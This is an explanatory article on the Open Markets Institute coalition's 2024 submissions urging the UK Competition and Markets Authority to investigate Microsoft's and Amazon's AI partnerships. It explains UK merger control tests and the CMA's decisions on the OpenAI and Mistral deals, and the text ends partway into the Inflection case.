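# Open Markets Institute submissions to the UK competition authority on AI foundation models and partnerships

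## The foundation models review and the UK merger rules

In January and May 2024 the Open Markets Institute (OMI), an American anti-monopoly think tank, joined other civil society groups in two submissions to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The groups asked the CMA to investigate Microsoft's deals with the AI developers OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's deal with Anthropic. In the second submission they also asked it to unwind any partnership that proved anti-competitive. The CMA decided it had no power to review three of the deals and cleared the fourth, Microsoft's deal with Inflection, after an initial investigation.

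The groups took some of their material from the CMA. In May 2023, the CMA opened a review of foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on vast amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. By April 2024, it had counted more than 90 partnerships between developers of these models and the largest technology companies, and had named partnerships as a risk to competition. But such a review gives the CMA no power over any particular deal. To act on a deal, it must use merger law, which requires it to establish first that the deal counts as a merger.

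### OMI, its allies and the CMA

OMI campaigns against monopoly through research and journalism. Adessium, a foundation that supports OMI, says it became an independent organisation in September 2017. Max von Thun runs OMI's European office from Brussels. According to his OMI staff profile, *Max von Thun*, he comes from London and advised UK parliamentarians on economic policy before he joined. He also spoke for OMI in its announcement of the January submission, *Civil Society Groups Urge UK to Investigate Microsoft's Monopolistic Partnership with OpenAI*, where he compared the partnership to earlier investments and acquisitions that he said technology giants had used to eliminate potential rivals.

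Seven groups signed the January submission: OMI, Article 19, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Foxglove, the Balanced Economy Project, Rebalance Now and the Mozilla Foundation. Article 19, a free-expression organisation, published it as *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024). It published the May submission as *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). Clean Up The Internet signed the May submission, but Mozilla did not. The groups did not disclose who drafted which parts, so the arguments should be attributed to the coalition and not to OMI alone.

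The CMA is the UK's main competition and consumer protection authority, a government department that works independently of ministers. It can review mergers, investigate whole markets and act against firms that break competition or consumer law.

### The review, May 2023 to April 2024

The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023 and gave interested parties until 2 June to respond. In the launch document, *AI Foundation Models: Initial review* (2023), it chose three themes: competition among model developers, the models' effect on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. It left copyright, data protection and the labour market to other authorities. It also did not assess the supply of advanced chips in detail, but took up that subject the following year.

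The report came out on 18 September 2023. In *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* (2023) the CMA made no finding against any company. It described better and worse ways in which the markets could develop, and proposed seven principles to steer them towards the better ones. The press release, the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, gives each a line:

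- accountability: developers and deployers answer for the outputs that consumers receive
- access: key inputs stay available without unnecessary restrictions
- diversity: a range of business models survives, both open and closed
- choice: businesses have enough options to decide how to use the models
- flexibility: they can switch between models or use several
- fair dealing: firms do not bundle products or favour their own in anti-competitive ways
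- transparency: consumers and businesses learn the risks and limits of what the models generate

The CMA collected reactions over the winter, then published a short update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical report on 16 April. In these it merged the flexibility principle into choice, leaving six final principles. Four lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb (Mostyn, Jay and colleagues, 2024) pointed out in *CMA Publishes Update on its Initial Review into AI Foundation Models* that the revised wording put more weight on "powerful partnerships". Under the access principle, such partnerships should not reduce others' ability to compete, and under fair dealing, firms should not use them to insulate themselves from competition.

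Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, presented the update to American competition lawyers in Washington. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase*, she said the CMA had been "curious" when it began the work and now had "real concerns". She also said competition authorities could almost certainly have responded faster to the rise of the large digital platforms.

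### The three risks

The concerns came down to three risks, which the CMA set out in full in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024).

Inputs are the most basic of them. A developer needs data, skilled staff and compute, which is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run models. Most developers rent compute from cloud providers, and the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build models. Such a firm could hold back an input to keep rivals from matching its own or its partner's model. It could also do so to protect an older business. For example, the owner of an established search engine gains by making capable models harder to build if a newcomer needs one to create a replacement. Chips were scarce when the CMA wrote this, and it expected competition for expert staff to favour the firms with the most money.

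Another risk arises where models reach their users. People tend to use the AI service that comes with their existing phone, search engine or office software, and the companies that control those products can pre-install or bundle their own models. The CMA gave the example of Microsoft, which had put its own models and OpenAI's into Office, Windows and Bing. The CMA accepted that such integration can be useful, but it was concerned about a feedback loop in which exclusive access to a leading model strengthens a product, the product gathers more data, and the data improves the next model.

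Partnerships are the third risk, and the one that mattered for OMI. A large firm with a strong position in compute or in customers has leverage when it negotiates with a developer that needs both. The CMA thought that such firms might use investments to "quash competitive threats", even threats that were still uncertain. It listed four features that would worry it more:

- one party already has power over an input that developers cannot do without
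- the models are highly capable, or have significant potential
- one party already has power in a market where firms could deploy the models
- one party gains influence over how the other develops or deploys its models, particularly if the two exchange information and their incentives align

The CMA identified "90+" partnerships since 2019 between six companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips) and firms that develop models, deploy them or supply tools for them. It used public sources and counted investments with or without an equity stake, as well as any relationship that either side called a partnership or collaboration. The total could therefore include both a deal to sell a model through a cloud company's marketplace and a multibillion-dollar investment. Most of the partnerships did not appear to involve a stake of half or more. The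 CMA also wrote that partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and a faster route to market, and that each needs judging on its own facts. The figure is therefore good evidence of how far the six companies' connections reach, but much weaker evidence of control.

### OMI's part in the review

Whether OMI took part in the review is unclear. No separate response from OMI has turned up on the CMA's website or among OMI's publications, but OMI may have sent one that was never published. The CMA said at the launch that it did not intend to publish summaries of the evidence it received, and its case page, *AI Foundation Models: initial review* (2023), has no list of respondents. The CMA's reports give only totals: over 70 stakeholders before September 2023, and later a workshop with 45 unnamed people from civil society and universities, which OMI may have attended. Some respondents published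 their papers themselves, including the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that advised the CMA to "go slow". While the review was running, OMI published its own report, *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), in which it argued that a handful of large companies had already positioned themselves to control the future of AI.

In their January submission, OMI and its allies used the CMA's terms to describe Microsoft as both an "upstream developer" and a "downstream service deployer". They argued that Microsoft's dual role made OpenAI more dependent on it and let it use OpenAI's technology to entrench itself in other markets.

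By May the coalition also had the April papers, and it claimed somewhat more than they supported. It opened its May submission with the 90 partnerships and then stated that these "distort competition", which the CMA had not found. Against Microsoft's deal with Mistral, it cited the CMA's remark that it would be concerned if the market did not sustain a range of models, including open-source ones. In the technical report, that remark is qualified by "if that resulted in less choice for consumers and businesses" and appears in a passage about government regulation. The coalition also left out contrary evidence. The CMA had noted more than 120 new models in about six months, at least 52 of them open-source, and several firms whose models rivalled GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

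The coalition and the CMA were closer than the coalition's tone suggests in suspecting that companies used partnerships to avoid merger control. In January, the coalition had accused large technology companies of disguising acquisitions as innocent agreements to escape scrutiny. In April, the CMA wrote that some partnerships may "have been structured" to avoid the merger rules.

The CMA had urged firms to align their business practices with the principles. The coalition replied that this amounted to asking dominant firms to stop the monopolistic behaviour of the last 20 years, and called it "unrealistic". That objection is fair if the principles are taken alone, since they are not binding and the firms that would have to comply are those with the most to lose. It is less fair to the CMA's wider programme, which by then included a market investigation into cloud services, an inquiry into Microsoft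 and OpenAI, and a promise to step up merger reviews. Parliament was also considering new digital markets powers.

There is little later evidence on the principles. Meta and the consultancy Accenture interviewed and surveyed 14 UK organisations for Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025). Fewer than half knew of the principles, and participants were unsure how to act on them or whether the CMA would use them in enforcement. Meta is one of the six companies in the CMA's count and has an interest in the findings. The coalition had doubted that the dominant firms would change their conduct, but a study of these 14 organisations, which included start-ups and a county council, does not test that. The CMA stood by the principles in *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* (2024), presenting them as its alternative to "heavy-handed, sweeping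 regulation", which it said could stunt growth.

### When a deal counts as a merger

That left merger control as the tool for dealing with particular partnerships. Cardell argued for using it more because some partnerships were so complex and opaque that the CMA might need its merger powers just to find out what was in them. She added that some deals might be harmful and still fall outside the merger rules.

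The rules come from the Enterprise Act 2002. Companies generally do not have to notify the CMA of a merger, but the CMA can open a case itself if the deal meets the three conditions for a "relevant merger situation".

Under the UK merger rules, two enterprises must cease to be distinct, which happens when they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so it need not be a whole company. UK law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, normally more than half of the votes. Below it is de facto control, where the investor can determine the company's policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to influence that policy materially. If an investor moves up from one level to the next, that can count as a new merger.

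An investor can have material influence over a company with only a small shareholding. Anyone with more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can block its special resolutions, which is usually enough for material influence. A much smaller stake can be enough if the investor has another source of influence over the company. Mostyn and colleagues cite the case of Richemont, a luxury goods group that was acquiring at most about 5–10% of the votes in Farfetch, an online fashion company. The CMA found that Richemont would be able to exercise material influence, partly because it was an important supplier and customer of Farfetch. A cloud company that buys a small stake in a developer and also sells it compute is in a similar position, so there was some precedent for the coalition's argument about influence.

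Industry groups disputed that these partnerships fell under the merger rules. The Washington technology think tank ITIF opened its *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership* (2023) by arguing that Microsoft and OpenAI did not meet the criteria for a relevant merger situation. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, made a similar argument for Amazon, on the grounds that it had a minority stake and no exclusivity, and that Anthropic would continue as a separate company.

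The deal must also meet one of two size tests. Under the turnover test, the target's UK sales had to exceed £70 million when the CMA made its 2024 decisions. The price of the deal is irrelevant, so an investment of billions in a developer with few British customers can fail this test. Under the share of supply test, the parties must together supply at least 25% of some kind of good or service in the UK, and the deal must increase that share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to describe the good or service and measure the share.

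Once a deal has been completed and its main facts are public, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

The CMA considers whether a deal may substantially lessen competition, the question that the coalition cared about, only if the deal meets all three conditions. It followed this order in December 2023, when it invited comments on whether the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI was a merger under the Act and, "if so", how it could affect competition. The CMA assesses the effect on competition in an initial review (Phase 1) and, if the concerns are serious enough, an in-depth investigation (Phase 2).

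An invented case shows how the middle condition can decide whether the CMA may review a deal. Alder, a cloud company, pays £2 billion for 18% of the votes in Birch, a model developer, and becomes its only supplier of compute. An 18% stake is too small to block a special resolution, but Birch cannot train a model without Alder, so the CMA could well find material influence. Birch has UK sales of £40 million, £30 million short of the turnover threshold. Alder supplies 15% of some AI service in the UK and Birch 8%. Their combined share is 23%, so the deal fails both size tests and the CMA must stop its review, even if Birch was the only rival that Alder feared. If Alder's share were 19%, the total would be 27%, with 8 points of it from the deal, and the CMA could continue. If Alder had the whole 27% and Birch none, the CMA could not continue, because the deal would not increase Alder's share.

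If the total is 27% and the parties completed and announced the deal on 1 March, the CMA has until about the end of June to refer it. It can consider whether Birch would have competed harder on its own, or whether Alder might now deny compute to Birch's rivals. If the total is 23%, the CMA would close the case as "found not to qualify", the label it later used in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), without deciding whether the deal harmed competition.

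## Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened this case because of events at OpenAI over five days in November 2023. OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, was a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit, and on 17 November the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that ended the case, sets out the sequence of events. On 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On the morning of 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join, and that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return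 and a largely new board.

The CMA took comments from 8 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. The coalition dated its submission 8 January, five days after the deadline. It is unknown whether the CMA accepted the submission, which it did not discuss in its published decision.

### The January submission

The seven groups argued that Microsoft and OpenAI did not deal with each other at arm's length. In the text that Article 19 published, they pointed to Microsoft's reported investment of $13 billion and to its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which let it keep rival cloud companies from doing business with OpenAI. They said Microsoft also appeared to have privileged access to OpenAI's technology and the right to license it to others. They added that Germany's competition authority had reviewed the partnership in 2023 and decided that Microsoft did not have to notify the deal, but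 that the case would need another review if Microsoft's influence grew. The groups thought the November events had met that condition.

The coalition put the most weight on Altman's return. Microsoft had reportedly pressed the board hard to reinstate him and then offered jobs to him and every other OpenAI employee. The coalition argued that this "effectively forced" the board to back down, and concluded that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings" on critical decisions. The Open Markets Institute said in its own announcement that the episode had made Microsoft's influence "clearer than ever".

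The coalition then named six issues for the CMA to investigate:

- operational independence: whether Microsoft lets OpenAI compete freely for its own customers
- strategic independence: whether Microsoft steers OpenAI's research away from what it would do alone or with other backers
- exclusivity: how much of OpenAI's technology only Microsoft can use
- privileged access: whether early or deeper access gives Microsoft's own products an unassailable lead
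- access to inputs: whether Microsoft makes it hard for OpenAI to supply other firms
- "reverse killer acquisition": whether Microsoft has slowed or dropped its own AI development because it can use OpenAI's

In a killer acquisition, a company buys a rival to shut down the rival's product. In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer gives up its own product, so the market loses a competitor even if the target thrives. The coalition's example was Cortana, a virtual assistant that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2023. The end of one older product is weak evidence, since Microsoft might have dropped it anyway. The coalition also asked which research teams Microsoft had shrunk and which staff it had moved to work related to OpenAI, and the answers would settle whether the partnership led Microsoft to give up competing work of its own.

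The contracts were secret, so the coalition worked mainly from press reports and company announcements, and it attached 22 questions. One important question was how much of Microsoft's investment came as computing time, and at what price. An investor that pays in computing time gets its money back as cloud revenue, and the developer cannot spend the computing time elsewhere. Other important questions were whether any agreement, written or tacit, restricted OpenAI from competing with Microsoft, whether the exclusive terms had an end date, and whether Microsoft could see the weights of OpenAI's models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The coalition also asked what Microsoft learned about OpenAI's business from hosting all of it.

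### ITIF's case against intervention

ITIF argued that there was no merger because the two firms were governed separately. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, which had dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. ITIF also quoted a Microsoft statement that it owned no part of OpenAI and was entitled only to a share of profits. ITIF described the integration of business operations as "at the heart of the concept of a merger". UK law sets a much lower threshold, since material influence is enough, and Microsoft itself later conceded the point.

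ITIF's arguments about competition were better. It said that Microsoft had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own AI projects with few results, so the partnership had removed no comparable rival to OpenAI. Other firms could build on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that lets outside software use them. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also offered competing models such as Meta's Llama 2. ITIF argued that OpenAI's models would probably not exist in their present form without Microsoft's computing power. It asked the CMA to defer to American regulators because both companies are American.

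The coalition and ITIF both drew on a *New Yorker* article by Charles Duhigg. The coalition used its account of Microsoft's pressure on the board, and ITIF used its account of the failure of Microsoft's earlier projects. That failure weakens the idea that Microsoft gave up a strong product, but it does not refute the reverse killer acquisition argument, which concerns what Microsoft might have built later without OpenAI's models.

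### Why influence was not enough

In May 2024 Microsoft conceded that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and the CMA agreed. The concession did Microsoft little harm and was not much of a victory for the coalition, because the CMA could no longer act on it.

The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019, because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI, which came with another $10 billion. The CMA again declined to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that. By the time it opened the case in December 2023, the four-month time limit for the original acquisition of influence had passed.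 If it ran from the July 2019 announcement, it ended that November, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The CMA could therefore gain jurisdiction only by finding that Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control.

Most of the coalition's evidence could not show that Microsoft's control over OpenAI had increased. Microsoft's exclusive role in computing dated from 2019 and its exclusive GPT-3 licence from 2020, and it had made its largest investment before the CMA's second refusal. Stronger evidence that Microsoft had long been influential therefore gave more support to the view that nothing had changed. Only events from November 2023 onwards could show an increase. The coalition's submission did not distinguish between levels of control. It argued that Microsoft had "significant influence", which Microsoft and the CMA already agreed on by then, although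 that influence did let the CMA count OpenAI's market share with Microsoft's in the Inflection case.

A prompt review in 2019, when Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI, would probably have failed as well. OpenAI had no UK sales, so it could not have met the turnover test, and it had no UK supply to add to Microsoft's share. By the time OpenAI had become large, Microsoft's influence was no longer new.

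OpenAI changed its position during the case. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it made a further submission about Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The CMA withheld most of the details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the examples were.

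### The coalition's claims and the CMA's findings

The CMA described Microsoft's role in Altman's return as that of "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for dismissing him had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board and dealt mostly with Altman and his colleagues, which does not fit well with the coalition's claim of heavy pressure on the directors. Microsoft influenced the choice of the new board only through Altman, and not decisively. But the CMA also found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Both the job offers and the staff's threats to accept them mattered. The coalition was right that Microsoft played a large part in the outcome but, on this evidence, wrong that Microsoft dictated it. ITIF had relied on the board's failure to consult Microsoft, which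 is evidence about the dismissal but has little bearing on the four days that followed.

The coalition's figure of $13 billion was accurate for Microsoft's investments up to January 2023. Its estimate of about $1 billion for the 2021 round was probably too low. The CMA withheld the amount, but the CMA's total implies roughly $2 billion. Despite this money, Microsoft had few formal rights, and its vetoes were mostly the kind that protect any financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right.

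Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The coalition cited this right as part of its evidence. By January 2025 the board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks. The CMA concluded that OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's money than before. But internal documents showed Microsoft using its position as largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

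The coalition's argument about compute held up best. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that this meant Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI. The exclusivity had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds, much as the coalition had claimed.

On 21 January 2025, Microsoft announced looser terms for OpenAI. It kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere if Microsoft did not meet its needs. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made way for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API. The CMA found that Microsoft still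 had a high degree of influence over OpenAI through compute, though less than before.

The coalition had also guessed correctly about technology. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, although OpenAI kept the right to use its own work. OpenAI also discussed some of its commercial plans with Microsoft. In early 2023 it approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI's talks with Apple about putting ChatGPT into Apple devices did lead to a deal, but Microsoft seems to have been content with it. The deal is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence than it first appears, since it does not show OpenAI overriding an objection.

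Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had also acted independently by adding ChatGPT features to Google Drive, a competitor of Microsoft's OneDrive, and by directly targeting Microsoft's existing business customers with ChatGPT Enterprise. These examples supported Microsoft's argument that it did not control OpenAI, but they are hard to reconcile with ITIF's claim that the two companies were not direct competitors.

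The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests on compute, new investors and deals with third parties. In *Open and shut?*, its commentary on the case, the law firm Macfarlanes says that concrete examples of a developer acting against its investor's interests will be an important part of companies' defence.

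The decision's weak point is its timing. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and relied particularly on recent changes, the most important of which came six weeks before it decided. It did not say whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier in the investigation. Macfarlanes suggested that the companies might have changed some terms in response to the inquiry. The CMA linked the new compute terms to OpenAI's demand for capacity, and both explanations could be true. If the inquiry did lead Microsoft to reduce its influence over OpenAI, the coalition achieved part of its aim without a finding in its favour.

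### What the CMA did not decide

The CMA's decision of 5 March 2025, published in full on 15 April, concerned only jurisdiction. The CMA wrote that the decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, said in the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* that no one should read the outcome as a "clean bill of health".

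The CMA's concerns when it opened the case overlapped with the coalition's. Like the coalition, it was concerned about access to inputs, in this case that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud services and office software. It also noted that the two companies overlapped in developing models, distributing them and selling chatbots. The CMA added a concern that was not on the coalition's list, that OpenAI might become such an important buyer of AI computing that its ties to Microsoft would affect competition among cloud providers. It did not discuss the reverse killer acquisition as a separate concern, and it did not publish answers to the coalition's questions about the price of computing time or the fate of Microsoft's own research teams.

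The competition lawyer Alex Haffner said in Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* that the CMA had decided on "purely procedural grounds". That is a fair description on harm to competition, but the CMA had spent 15 months examining control, reviewing internal documents and making repeated requests for information, although the formal inquiry ran only from 4 to 5 March.

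OMI does not appear to have published a reaction. Foxglove, which had signed the submission with OMI, told the BBC that ministers had let the industry "defang" the CMA, and linked the outcome to the recent appointment of a former Amazon executive as interim chair. Its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, also complained that the CMA had decided "everything was absolutely fine all along", although the CMA had expressly made no such finding. Microsoft welcomed the decision and said the partnership promoted competition.

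### The partnership since the decision

The companies have rewritten their agreement twice since then, and each time Microsoft gave up exclusive rights. The terms in late 2026 differ a good deal from those the coalition attacked:

| | January 2024 | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity and hosts the API exclusively | OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but its products normally launch first on Azure |
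| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive, with exceptions | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped share of profits | Capped share of profits | About 27% of the company |
| Revenue sharing | In both directions | In both directions | From OpenAI to Microsoft only, until 2030 and up to a cap |

Microsoft and OpenAI first rewrote the terms of their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion. It gave up its right of first refusal on compute, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft had already conceded that it had material influence over OpenAI, so a stake of this size would not by itself amount to a new merger.

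Among the changes in the announcement, Microsoft also listed that it "can now independently pursue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities), which implies that the earlier agreement had limited its freedom to do so. This supports the coalition's point about a reverse killer acquisition more than the Cortana example did, although Microsoft had kept developing smaller models of its own in the meantime. The announcement also indicates that Microsoft's rights extended to the weights and architecture of OpenAI's models, which the coalition had asked about in 2024.

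Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement a second time on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could serve customers on any cloud. Amazon had earlier said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but took no legal action. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that Microsoft kept its 27% stake. By June, Microsoft was building its own advanced models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presented as direct competition with OpenAI. If Microsoft did hold back its own development for a time, it has since resumed it.

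These changes fit the CMA's view that OpenAI could pursue its own interests against Microsoft's. They also mean the exclusive licence lasted more than two years after the coalition complained about it, a long time in this industry. The financial ties have grown. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising.

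## Mistral, Inflection and Anthropic

In April 2024, while the OpenAI case was still open, the CMA asked for comments on three more deals: Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's staff, and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Comments were due by 9 May, and the coalition missed this deadline too. Writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties on 13 May, Shrishak (2024) announced the May submission in *The UK Competition Authority Should Investigate the AI Partnerships now*.

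None of the CMA's decisions on these deals mentions the coalition or discusses its evidence. Joel Bamford of the CMA said in Computer Weekly that an initial review includes feedback from consumer groups and policy organisations as well as businesses. But the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists its sources of evidence as the companies, investors, competitors and potential customers, with no campaign groups.

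### One strategy in several forms

The coalition argued that the three deals differed in form but served one strategy. In the text that Article 19 published, the coalition said large technology companies wanted to bring promising start-ups under their control before they became a serious threat, and had "carefully structured" the deals to avoid scrutiny. It compared this strategy to the more than $20 billion a year that Google spent on search partnerships and exclusive deals, which the US government was then challenging in court. It concluded that authorities who wait until a company has locked in its position find that position very hard to undo.

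The evidence of Microsoft's intent was mixed. The coalition quoted a partner at Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, who said of the Inflection deal that large technology companies would now get a start-up's technology and team without approval from US competition authorities. The partner was an informed outsider, so this opinion is not evidence of what Microsoft intended.

The coalition also quoted emails, made public through the Google case, that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, exchanged on 12 June 2019. Scott complained that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", which the coalition took to mean investing in OpenAI. Microsoft announced its partnership with OpenAI 40 days later. The coalition said the exchange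 "effectively concedes" that Microsoft was investing to make up for competitive failures.

The emails are good evidence that Microsoft invested in OpenAI to catch up, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to suppress a rival, since a company that catches up through a partner may compete harder. Nadella also wrote that Microsoft would make sure its own infrastructure staff delivered. The emails cannot show what Microsoft wanted from Inflection or Mistral, which did not exist until 2022 and 2023.

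Most of the issues on the coalition's list came from the January submission. The main addition was whether the deals would together create oligopolies throughout the AI industry. Merger law is poorly suited to that question because the CMA reviews one deal at a time. In the Inflection case, the CMA noted the other partnerships forming across the market but said it was unlikely to assess in detail any changes that third parties would make anyway.

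The coalition also asked the CMA to consider Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, the UK's ban on anti-competitive agreements. The request was sensible because the ban can apply even if neither company gains influence over the other and the deal falls below the size tests for mergers. The CMA would instead have to show that the terms of an agreement, such as an exclusive supply clause, harmed competition. The CMA's decisions on the three deals cover only merger law.

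The submission also contains factual errors. The coalition wrote that Microsoft had a "49% stake" in OpenAI, when it had a right to a share of profits. This matters because a real stake of that size would normally bring material influence. The coalition also described Microsoft's investment in Mistral as a minority shareholding, although Microsoft had bought bonds, and once called Kevin Scott "Frank".

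### Microsoft and Mistral

Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, and Microsoft announced their partnership on 26 February 2024. Mistral committed to using Microsoft's Azure cloud and to offering its main commercial models there for a number of years that the CMA withheld. Microsoft put €15 million into bonds that would convert into shares at a future funding round. The companies also left open the possibility of joint research, including models for particular industries.

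The coalition accepted that the investment was small, but argued that the tie to Azure gave Microsoft far more influence than the money did. Switching clouds is expensive, so Mistral would have little reason to leave even without an exclusivity clause, and its spending would strengthen a cloud business with about 25% of the market. The coalition also believed Microsoft had already changed Mistral's strategy. Mistral had focused on open-source models, but on the day of the announcement it launched a closed one, Mistral Large.

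The CMA opened its formal inquiry on 16 May and closed it the next day, four days after the coalition's submission, according to the timetable in *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA explained why it had concluded that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral. At Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft's bonds would convert into less than 1% of the shares. Microsoft had no board seat and no special voting or veto rights. Azure made up a "relatively modest proportion" of Mistral's contracted compute, and Mistral would get most of its compute elsewhere for nearly all of the agreement's term. Mistral was also free to sell through others, and by mid-May Mistral Large was available on Amazon's cloud and on Snowflake, a data platform.

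These facts are fairly good evidence against the claim about cloud lock-in, since a developer that buys most of its compute elsewhere is not very dependent on Azure, but they do not address the claim about closed models. The CMA mentioned that Mistral had released both open and closed models but did not discuss whether Microsoft had prompted the change. The coalition's evidence for a link was little more than the coincidence of dates and a press report that some people suspected one. Mistral must have started work on the model well before the announcement, though it may already have been talking to Microsoft when it started.

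On the general principle, the CMA was closer to the coalition, which had argued that influence can come from infrastructure rather than shares. The CMA wrote that an agreement to supply compute can give the supplier material influence if the developer becomes dependent enough for the supplier to influence its commercial policy. Exclusive terms that "lock in" the developer could have this effect, as could limits on how it sells its technology. The CMA said the same of distribution agreements.

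Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, reported that some technology companies disliked the test. One critic asked what its "limiting principle" was, and Hirst wondered whether it would cover Netflix's use of Amazon's cloud. It probably would not, because the CMA required influence over commercial policy and not just dependence. But the CMA did not indicate how much dependence is too much. Hirst was also surprised that the CMA had examined such a small investment so closely, and pointed out that young developers lack the staff and knowledge to deal with these inquiries.

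The decision covers the partnership only "in its current form", so the CMA could look again if Microsoft's stake grew, as the coalition expected it to. In September 2025 Mistral received a much larger investment than Microsoft's, in a €1.7 billion funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection, an American start-up, made Pi, a chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also signed several agreements with the company they left behind:

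- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, worth $620 million according to the coalition
- a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring, for which the coalition gave a figure of $30 million
- a larger line of credit for Inflection
- technical help from the departed staff during a transition period

The coalition said Microsoft had "completely hollowed out" Inflection, a competitor, and called the deal a killer acquisition. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion and had released a new model, Inflection-2.5, only 12 days before Microsoft announced the hiring. Afterwards, Inflection turned to testing and adjusting models for businesses. The coalition thought the deal had almost certainly influenced this change and that internal documents would probably show this.

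#### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business. It said that the employees had each chosen to accept a job, that Inflection had kept Pi and its technology, and that the licence only protected the new recruits from legal action over what they already knew.

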